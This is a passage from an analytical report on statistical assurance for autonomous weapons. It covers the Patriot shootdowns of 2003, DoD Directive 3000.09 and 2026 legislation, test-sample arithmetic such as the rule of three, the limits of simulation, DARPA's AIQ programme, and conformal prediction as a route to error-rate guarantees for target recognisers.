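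This weakens the safeguard of letting a munition attack only if a second one agrees. Jacques calculates that such a rule could raise the chance of mission success from 20% to 49% where false attacks are common, but the calculation assumes that the two munitions err independently. If each had a 10% error rate, they would then agree on a wrong target 1% of the time, compared with 1.45% in the example with three kinds of object. If both ran the same frozen neural network and saw the same view, the second would always repeat the first one's mistake, and the rate would be 10%. Jacques suggests sending munitions in from different directions, which reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

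Shared errors matter more as the number of copies grows. Suppose ten munitions each pass one civilian lorry a day and have a long-run error rate of 10%, and the army replaces used munitions overnight. The errors could be independent. They could also all come from a condition such as low sun, which occurs on one day in five and gives every munition a 50% chance of error. Or they could all come from a new type of lorry that the network always mistakes for a target, with every lorry being of this type on one day in ten and none on the other days.

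| Result for one day | Independent errors | Low sun | New type of lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful engagements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.2% | 12% | 10% |
| Chance of ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 |

The average is the same in every column, so a trial that reported only the average couldn't distinguish them. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one wrongful engagement, a number a buyer might ask for, from 65% to 10%. But the worst day goes from practically impossible to about three times a month. A limit on the chance of any wrongful engagement would favour the weapon with the mass failures, so a useful bound also has to cover how many can happen at once.

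Scharre considers it a central difference between autonomous weapons and people that a software flaw in one weapon is probably in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He is right about the software, but the contrast with people is weaker because armies train soldiers to respond alike. The American missile crews in Iraq in 2003 had all learned to trust the same computer system.

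### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computer uses criteria that engineers programmed to classify whatever the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, it needs an operator's approval to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

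The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado's flight profile met the Patriot system's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also didn't answer the coded radio signal used for identification friend or foe (IFF), probably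 because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, their computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. A separate US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, came to the same conclusion and described the shot as "perceived self-defence".

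*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was hit about ten days later. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. The system then reported a ballistic missile, and a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once.

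There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

The Board's summary gives a simpler version, in which the system classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the ground computer classified an object that did not exist, rather than misclassifying the F/A-18. An error rate per object can't include such a failure because there is no object to count. A bound would need a separate rate for phantom tracks, perhaps per hour of radar operation.

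People decided to fire at the Tornado, so it was not strictly the victim of an autonomous weapon. The F/A-18 case comes closer, because nobody intended to launch at that moment. Hawley doubts that the distinction means much in practice, because he considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be effectively fully automated.

### Very many chances to fail

The Board attributed the losses partly to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and there were about 60 Patriot fire units, so units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even failures of very low probability could then lead to a shootdown. If there were two million such observations and each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86%.

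The same two losses can look negligible or alarming, depending on the denominator. They amount to one per million observations on that assumption, or one per 20,500 flights. But Patriot engaged only 11 targets, the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were wrong. (Ding gives three out of 12, including an incident in which Patriot did not fire but an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.)

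The high share of wrong engagements came from the mix of aircraft and missiles, just as the search munition's risk came from the traffic on the ground. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 and thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks, not to these conditions. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of its engagements.

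The Board's figure of millions probably overstates the number of independent chances for error. A transponder that has lost power stays silent for the whole flight, so a thousand radar observations of that aircraft are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Patriot would classify an aircraft as a missile every time it matched the criteria and did not answer, as happened with the Tornado. The probability of error was low only because a silent aircraft would rarely descend towards a battery in that way, and the planners had some warning that the chance of this was not negligible. The Board noted that the main IFF mode had already performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the determination to fix it.

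### What the written rules had secured

Patriot's classification criteria specified how the computer should behave. In the Tornado's case, the computer followed those criteria and the crew followed their own. The specification made the computer's behaviour consistent, but it did not ensure that the objects meeting the criteria over Kuwait would be missiles.

Part of the trouble was that Patriot's rules were adapted from another system. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which people would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where the computer is considerably more likely to misclassify what it tracks. As with the M85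 bomblet, the cause was distribution shift, not learning. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues had concluded that its algorithms were too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

One large advantage of written criteria was that people could check them against the facts. Before the war, someone could have worked out whether the computer would classify an aircraft as a missile if it flew a planned approach route into a Kuwaiti base with a failed transponder. After the war, the inquiry could identify the criteria as too broad and recommend how to narrow them. With a neural network, investigators could have replayed the Tornado's track and reproduced the error, but they would have had no criteria to read, and retraining the network on similar tracks might have changed its response to other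 tracks.

That advantage matters only if people use it. Ding, citing Scharre, reports that operational testing had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected it nor included it in operators' training. A bound on shootdowns per 1,000 friendly flights, stated for conditions that included silent transponders, would at least have let an air commander weigh the danger against the threat from Iraqi missiles, though it would not have shown which criterion to change.

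After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they fired no more missiles during the campaign. The Army later added oversight and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly aircraft also remain at risk from other weapons in the region. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on December 4.

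## United States weapons testing: how much a test record can show

Before the Army took Patriot to Iraq in 2003, testers had found that it could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the Army did not correct the fault. American policy now makes testing a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon. The main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. Together, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts; that it will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for input; and that it is robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

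The glossary defines minimizing unintended engagements as reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as getting the risk as low as possible by never firing. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow, so it is broader than a wrongful engagement.

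Together, these phrases have the form of a probabilistic bound. They include a failure (unintended engagements), a rate ("acceptable levels"), a degree of confidence ("sufficient") and a set of operating conditions ("realistic operational environments"). The directive gives no numbers for the rate or the confidence, and no unit for the rate, such as encounters, flights or hours.

The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The Under Secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the parts that do, the corresponding duty is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles on AI. The recogniser is one of these parts, so it has the vaguest requirement even though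 a number would help most there.

The directive asks for testing to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. There is a decent argument for leaving a single percentage out of the directive, because it would be wrong for most weapons. A drone that jams radars, for example, can be allowed more mistakes than one that bombs them. But a standard that varies by weapon still needs a figure for each, and the directive does not require a programme to state one.

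Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision don't need this approval, but they still need the testing. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, and according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call the approach of the 2012 version "control-by-design". Under this approach, people exercise most of their judgment while designing and testing the weapon rather than while it is flying, so it relies heavily on the tests.

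### The HALO Act and its rival

The 2023 directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, when several members of Congress proposed turning parts of it into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8 as S. 4697. Much of the bill follows the directive closely, including the phrase "sufficient confidence". It also requires officials to verify before fielding a weapon that its outcomes are "sufficiently accurate", and to plan tests of its "predictability of effects", but it sets no rate for confidence, accuracy or predictability.

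Its best addition is a requirement to test with "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions", which any trial for wrongful engagements needs. The directive has no equivalent requirement.

The missing rate would matter more under the HALO Act than under the directive, because the bill could force weapons out of use. Within 180 days of the bill taking effect, the Secretary of Defense would have to review every covered weapon in use and immediately stop using any that he could not attest was compliant. Given the same test record, one Secretary could withdraw a weapon and another could keep it without either clearly breaking the law.

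The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill largely tracks a different proposal, a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would also require "sufficient confidence" without specifying a rate, but it contains one comparative standard. The Secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he found it "safer and more reliable" than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision, and if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

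According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the equivalent House committee's draft would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, including software that helps choose targets but does not fire weapons.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly the imagined loitering munition past 300 harmless vehicles and it attacks none of them. Its true error rate may still be above zero, but testers can use the result to estimate how high that rate could plausibly be.

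If each independent trial has a probability p of a wrongful engagement, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Claiming with 95% confidence, after 300 clean trials, that the munition's error rate is below 1% means that if the rate were 1% or higher, testers would see such a record at most about 5% of the time.

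For other numbers of trials, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

upper bound on the error rate = 3/n

and statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean trials support a bound of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Each tenfold improvement in the claim costs ten times as many trials.

Errors make the bound worse by more than people tend to expect. Two wrongful engagements in 200 trials look like a rate of 1%, but a weapon with a true rate of 3% would do that well about 6% of the time. The 95% upper bound is 3.1%. To support a claim of 1%, the testers need a much longer record:

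| Wrongful engagements seen | Trials needed for a 1% bound at 95% confidence | Rate seen in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of at least one error in 300 trials. The maker will then reasonably want to fix something and start again, but a reviewer should ask how many times this happened. If a munition's true error rate is 1% and the fixes achieve nothing, ten attempts at 300 trials give it about a 40% chance of at least one clean record. A report that described only the clean attempt would claim 95% confidence without justification.

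The comparison in the Coons–Reed bill would take even more trials because it involves two unknown error rates. If the unsupervised weapon errs in 0.5% of encounters and the supervised one in 1%, testers would need roughly 3,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Independent and representative trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, meaning that once you know the error rate, the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the next. Independence is hard to achieve on test ranges, where the same dozen vehicles stand in the same places under the same sky conditions, and the aircraft often flies the same route. With a frozen neural network, 300 passes over one parked lorry in unchanged light amount to about one trial.

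Survey statisticians have a formula for the less extreme cases. If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 clean runs over ten days, with 30 runs a day, where everything within a day is similar. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 44, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 7%. If each day's runs all succeed or fail together, they are worth ten, and the bound is 26%.

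Worse, a clean record contains no information about ρ, because testers estimate this correlation from how failures cluster, and there are no failures. They have to assume a value based on earlier weapons or what they know about the range, and the bound depends heavily on that assumption.

The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. If 270 of the 300 runs took place over desert and 30 over towns, the record supports a bound of 1% for that mix but only 9.5% for towns. Testers who want a 1% bound for desert, town and woodland separately, by day and by night, in clear air and in haze, need about 3,600 clean trials, 300 for each of the twelve combinations. Separate bounds matter because an enemy who knows that the weapon is weak over towns at night can put his radars there.

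Directive 3000.09 calls for confidence in a weapon's performance against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is the right thing to test, but it is very hard to express as a rate because enemies don't think of new disguises at any natural frequency. Testers can have specialists try to fool the weapon, and the HALO Act would require guidance on such "red-team" assessments. These assessments show which tricks worked, but the share that worked is not an error rate that an army can expect in war.

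### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who certify aircraft met an extreme form of this problem decades ago, when a common target for software whose failure could crash an airliner was one failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical test could establish that rate. By the rule of three, establishing it with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

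They also ruled out the obvious workaround of running two separately written programs and relying on both not failing at once. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail together only once in 100 million hours. But the only direct way to show that the failures are independent to that degree is to test the pair for hundreds of millions of hours. Experiments had also found that programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

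Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational observer should expect after seeing a system work. For trials, suppose the observer begins with no opinion and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

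(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a long run of clean trials, such as 300, the chance of another clean run of the same length is only about 50%. After those 300 trials, the chance that an army gets through its next 3,000 encounters without a wrongful engagement is 9%.

The two papers do not show that testing weapons is futile, because nobody asks a weapon to meet a standard of one in a billion. But even much looser standards require a lot of testing. A search munition that flies past 100 civilian vehicles on each mission needs an error rate of about 0.01% per vehicle to keep the chance of a wrongful engagement to 1% per mission. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 independent encounters without an error, and an army that flew 1,000 such missions at that rate should still expect about ten wrongful engagements.

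### Modest targets and older evidence

One response is to settle for a looser bound, such as 1% per encounter. Testers can easily reach that bound because the flight tests Jacques describes carry the sensor on an ordinary aircraft and use up no munitions. Testers can collect many encounters in a day, though they must keep changing the vehicles and places.

If the commander limits the search to an area with five civilian vehicles instead of 100, a 1% risk per mission allows an error rate of up to 0.2% per vehicle. About 1,500 encounters without an error would support that rate, a twentieth of the earlier number. The limits on area and duration that the ICRC wants would therefore also reduce the amount of testing needed.

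Another reply is that testers usually have some earlier evidence, which may include results for a previous version, for the camera alone, or for a similar weapon. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with new trials by giving the old evidence a weight. If engineers decide that the old evidence is equivalent to 2,700 clean trials, 300 new clean trials bring the total to 3,000 and the bound to about 0.1%.

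The arithmetic is correct, but nine-tenths of the support for that bound now comes from the engineers' judgment. To reach 0.01% with the same 300 trials, they would have to count their earlier knowledge as 29,700 trials. Littlewood and Strigini observed that Bayesian methods can produce extreme confidence after a modest test only if the engineers were extremely confident before it. The methods do at least make this assumption explicit, so a reviewer can ask why the earlier evidence counts as 2,700 trials and redo the calculation with 500.

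An old test record should usually get little weight after a learned recogniser is retrained, because retraining can change a network's answers unpredictably. The Coons–Reed bill treats each verification as valid for three years and extends it to any "substantially similar variant", which in effect gives the old record full weight. An official could fairly call a retrained network similar if it has the same structure, camera and purpose as its predecessor, even though no one has yet checked whether it attacks the same things.

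### Simulation

A computer can run a million simulated encounters overnight without endangering anyone. Directive 3000.09 calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when testers check software after a change, and both Senate bills repeat the phrase. Simulation is very useful for this because testers can run the old and new versions through the same million scenes and look for any in which only the new version attacks an ambulance.

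Using simulation to support a low error rate is much harder. A million clean simulated encounters support a bound of three in a million, but only for the simulated world. The step to the real one requires a second term:

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate at which reality and simulation disagree

More computing shrinks the first term but not the second, the disagreement between the simulator and reality. To measure that disagreement, testers have to fly real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the results. If 300 of 300 agree, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below 1%. The bound on the real error rate is then also about 1%, the same bound that 300 error-free flights would give without the simulator.

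That calculation slightly understates how far simulation can be trusted, because physical knowledge can justify more trust than 300 comparisons do on their own. Engineers understand how a radar pulse travels and weakens, and few would demand a new flight test for every distance. Physical knowledge gives less support to simulated pictures of streets, because a network may react to details of real images that the simulator leaves out, or to faint regularities in the simulated ones that no person would notice. A simulated enemy also uses only the tricks that a programmer has thought of. A simulation of the M85 bomblet would have contained the twenty or so faults its engineers knew about, but much of the bomblet's failure rate in Lebanon came from a cause that investigators could only guess at.

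The draft text under discussion at the Geneva talks in 2026 mentioned tests based on "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots objected in *Box IV* (2026), a statement it delivered on March 4, that such tests could only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave, and that more complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way".

Stop Killer Robots' warning is mostly right, but determinism is the wrong criterion for deciding which weapons are hard to test by simulation. A frozen image recogniser is fully deterministic and still hard to test this way, because the world it looks at is hard to reproduce. A weapon with some randomness in its steering, flying over open sea, could be much easier to test. The campaign's argument about complexity is stronger. When several machines react to one another and to the people below, small inaccuracies in the simulation can build up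 until the simulated battle no longer resembles any real one.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the weapon attacks a school bus in a simulated scene, testers can stage that scene on a range and see whether it does the same there. A failure confirmed this way is solid evidence even if the simulator was crude. How much a million runs without a failure show depends on how accurately the simulator represents the real world.

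### Retesting, and who does it

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that any change made after the first operational tests has not degraded critical safety features. The senior officials must review a variant again if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

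These demands conflict. Quick correction would have helped after the Tornado was lost in 2003, but a bound covers only the tested version. An army that retrained its recogniser every month would therefore need 300 new encounters without a failure each month to keep claiming a bound of even 1%. An easier alternative is to replay a fixed library of recorded encounters for each new version. This works well at first, but developers learn which recordings cause trouble and adjust the network until it passes. After that, a clean score mainly shows that the network can handle the library.

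Field records could fill part of the gap. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The HALO Act proposes something similar. To turn incident counts into a rate, the Pentagon would also have to record how many harmless objects its weapons passed without attacking, which neither bill clearly requires.

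A committee of the US National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems with AI in them. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, recommended putting a senior official in charge of the problem and testing continuously through a system's life.

Much of the missing guidance now exists and applies across the Department of Defense. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests during development and calls for "iterative approaches" as a system's abilities grow. The defence act for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute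 for Law & AI.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office at the centre of the testing system, has meanwhile shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone independent of the weapon buyers would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying that much of its work was redundant and slowed fielding. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft, however, would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies.

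Some of the testing may move to a new command. The Senate draft would create one for drones, and a committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would have "some test and evaluation authorities". Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Testers inside such a command would be close to the weapons and the soldiers who use them, and could probably retest a new version faster than a distant office could. However, they would also answer to commanders who were waiting for that version.

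## DARPA's AI Quantified programme and conformal prediction: guarantees for learned systems

Testing alone takes an impractical number of trials to support a very low error rate, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. In June 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, sought mathematics that could improve on testing. Its call for research proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, launched a programme of the same name (AIQ) to enable "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI", meaning systems that produce text or pictures, such as chatbots. DARPA cited Directive 3000.09 and stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist".

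On its web page for the programme, DARPA criticises the use of quizzes to test AI systems, because a system that answers a question correctly may get a simple rewording of it wrong. AIQ is meant to produce guarantees that also hold for questions outside the test. It has three levels of ambition. The lowest is to predict a model's results on specific problems, and the next is to predict them on whole classes of problems, such as logical reasoning. The highest is to work out which model design suits a class of problems, ideally before anyone trains the model.

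Theory teams derive the guarantees and evaluation teams check them on full-size models. No organisation can lead both kinds of team, which stops theorists from evaluating their own guarantees. The programme has two 18-month phases. For specific problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5% of the value that testers later measure.

This target limits the error in the prediction, not how often the model fails. A theory would meet it by correctly predicting that a model fails half the time. If the 5% means percentage points, a theory could also meet it by predicting 99% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 94%, which would make six times as many errors as predicted.

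Work on the programme began in 2025. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a contract notice, dates an award to the research institute SRI International to May 15. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build MAGNET, the software that tests the programme's theories. The workshop paper *MAGNET* describes "evaluation cards" on which a theorist states a claim and its assumptions so that others can try to falsify it. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a July 2026 talk reviewing the programme after a year, its manager, Shafto, still described the field as having "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), the talk also covered using AI to translate the programme's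 theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026), an AIQ-funded paper, presents a way to predict a language model's benchmark score from very few of its answers. The method treats two models as similar if they answer similar questions in similar ways, then uses the known scores of similar models. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. With one answer per task, the average error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for just marking that answer. With eight answers per task, marking them was more accurate than the method (0.092 against 0.109), but a combination of methods reduced the error to 0.073.

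That is useful to someone choosing between chatbots, but a prediction that is off by 0.07 is far too inaccurate for a weapon with a claimed error rate of 0.01. The paper's theorem guarantees that, given enough other models to compare with, the predictions are at least as good as those of an older method, but it does not limit how often a model fails. AIQ does not appear to have produced a guarantee for any target recogniser by late 2026.

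*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that quantitative guarantees in general cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced AI systems. But guarantees are much easier to give for a target recogniser that chooses among a handful of labels than for a chatbot, and conformal prediction has been a practical method for such systems since the 1990s.

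### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a model's predictions a guaranteed error rate without requiring any knowledge of how the model works. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method returns a set of labels, instead of a single one, that contains the true label with the required probability (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*).

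Suppose the imagined munition's network sorts vehicles into radar vehicles, lorries and buses, and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, then goes like this:

1. Hold out n labelled pictures that the network did not see in training. Here n is 19.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the network did, as 1 minus its score for the true label. If it gave a bus a "bus" score of 0.9, the result is 0.1.
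3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, here 10%, and calculate (1 − α)(n + 1), rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
4. Sort the 19 results from smallest to largest and take the 18th. Suppose it is 0.62.
5. For a new picture, output every label for which 1 minus the network's score is at most 0.62, which means every label with a score of at least 0.38.

Three new pictures might come out as follows.

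| Picture | Radar vehicle | Lorry | Bus | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Radar vehicle |
| B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Radar vehicle, lorry |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | None |

A sensible rule for the munition would be to attack only when the set contains "radar vehicle" and nothing else. It would attack the vehicle in picture A and leave the other two alone. A munition with an ordinary recogniser, which picks the label with the highest score, would have attacked all three.

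The guarantee, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, state it, is

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true label ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that no two results tie. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the 19 held-out pictures and the new one could have come up in any order with equal probability. The proof is short. If all 20 are exchangeable, the new picture's result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set misses the true label only if that rank is 19 or 20, and the chance of this is 2 in 20, or 10%.

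The guarantee holds even if the network is very inaccurate, but its sets will then usually contain every label, so the munition will rarely fire. Having too few held-out pictures has the same effect. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% takes at least 99 of them, and with fewer the method has to output every label every time. Designers can make the sets smaller by changing how they score a picture in step 2. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), which covers a task fairly close to target recognition, describes scoring rules that penalize large sets. The choice of rule affects how often the munition can act, but not the guaranteed error rate.

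The main difference from the trials in the previous section is that conformal prediction starts from the error rate the buyer wants and makes the recogniser's outputs cautious enough to meet it. Testers who fly 300 encounters measure whatever error rate the recogniser has.

### What the rate is a rate of

With the firing rule above, a wrongful engagement can happen only when the true label is missing from the set. At α = 1%, at most 1% of all encounters therefore end in a wrongful engagement. As with Patriot, the share of attacks that are wrong can be far higher. If ten of 1,000 objects are radars and the munition hits all ten, the guarantee allows ten wrongful engagements on average, which would be half of its attacks.

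The probability also averages over the held-out samples that could have been drawn, so it isn't yet a bound with a confidence level. In the example with 19 pictures, there is about an 8% chance that the sample drawn leaves the munition with a true error rate above 20%. Larger samples reduce the problem. With 999 held-out pictures and α at 1%, the maker takes the 990th result in step 4 and can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.6%. If the maker takes the 995th instead, the true rate is below 1% with more than 95% confidence. The bound then has a named error, a rate and a confidence level, but the sets are somewhat larger. A lawyer should ask whether a maker is quoting the average probability or the bound with a confidence level, because people call both "guaranteed".

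### Averages, groups and individuals

A munition that wrongly attacks 1% of all the objects it encounters may still attack 20% of the buses. This happens if one object in 20 is a bus, and the munition attacks one bus in five and nothing else that it shouldn't.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. The average would give a young patient little reassurance, just as a weapon's average accuracy would give little to people on a bus.

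Barber and colleagues explain that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions, and credit the proof to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. A method that predicts a number, such as a change in blood pressure, could give one only with ranges that are infinitely wide on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version of the result that also covers labels. For a munition at α = 1%, the set for almost any picture would have to include "bus" at least 99% of the time, however clearly the picture showed a radar. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility in a different way.

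The same picture almost never comes up twice, so the held-out sample contains no evidence about that particular picture. Without an assumption that links it to similar pictures, nobody can rule out that it is an exception. Statisticians can supply that link by assuming smoothness, for example that similar pictures nearly always have the same label. This is hard to defend when targets are camouflaged to look like their surroundings, or when a harmless crane lorry looks like a target.

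Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, whichever subgroup anyone might pick afterwards. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. The paper's main theorem is that no method does essentially better. To keep a munition's error rate below 1% in every group that makes up at least a twentieth of the traffic, the overall error rate would have to be 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 held-out pictures and probably very large prediction sets.

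Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups named in advance. The maker collects held-out pictures of buses and decides whether "bus" belongs in the set by comparing the new picture's result with those of the held-out buses alone. It does the same for lorries, so each kind of vehicle gets its own guarantee. With at least 99 bus pictures, the munition attacks at most 1% of buses, on average over samples.

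This also helps with some kinds of distribution shift. If the munition attacks at most 1% of each kind of harmless vehicle, it attacks at most 1% of harmless vehicles in any mixture of those kinds, so the guarantee still holds when an army moves it from the desert to a container port. The crane lorries that the network always mistakes for radar vehicles would need their own label and sample. The method would then add "crane lorry" to the set for almost anything that looked like one, including many real radars, and the munition would fly past them. This would make the people in the lorries safer and the weapon less useful, which seems to be the right trade-off.

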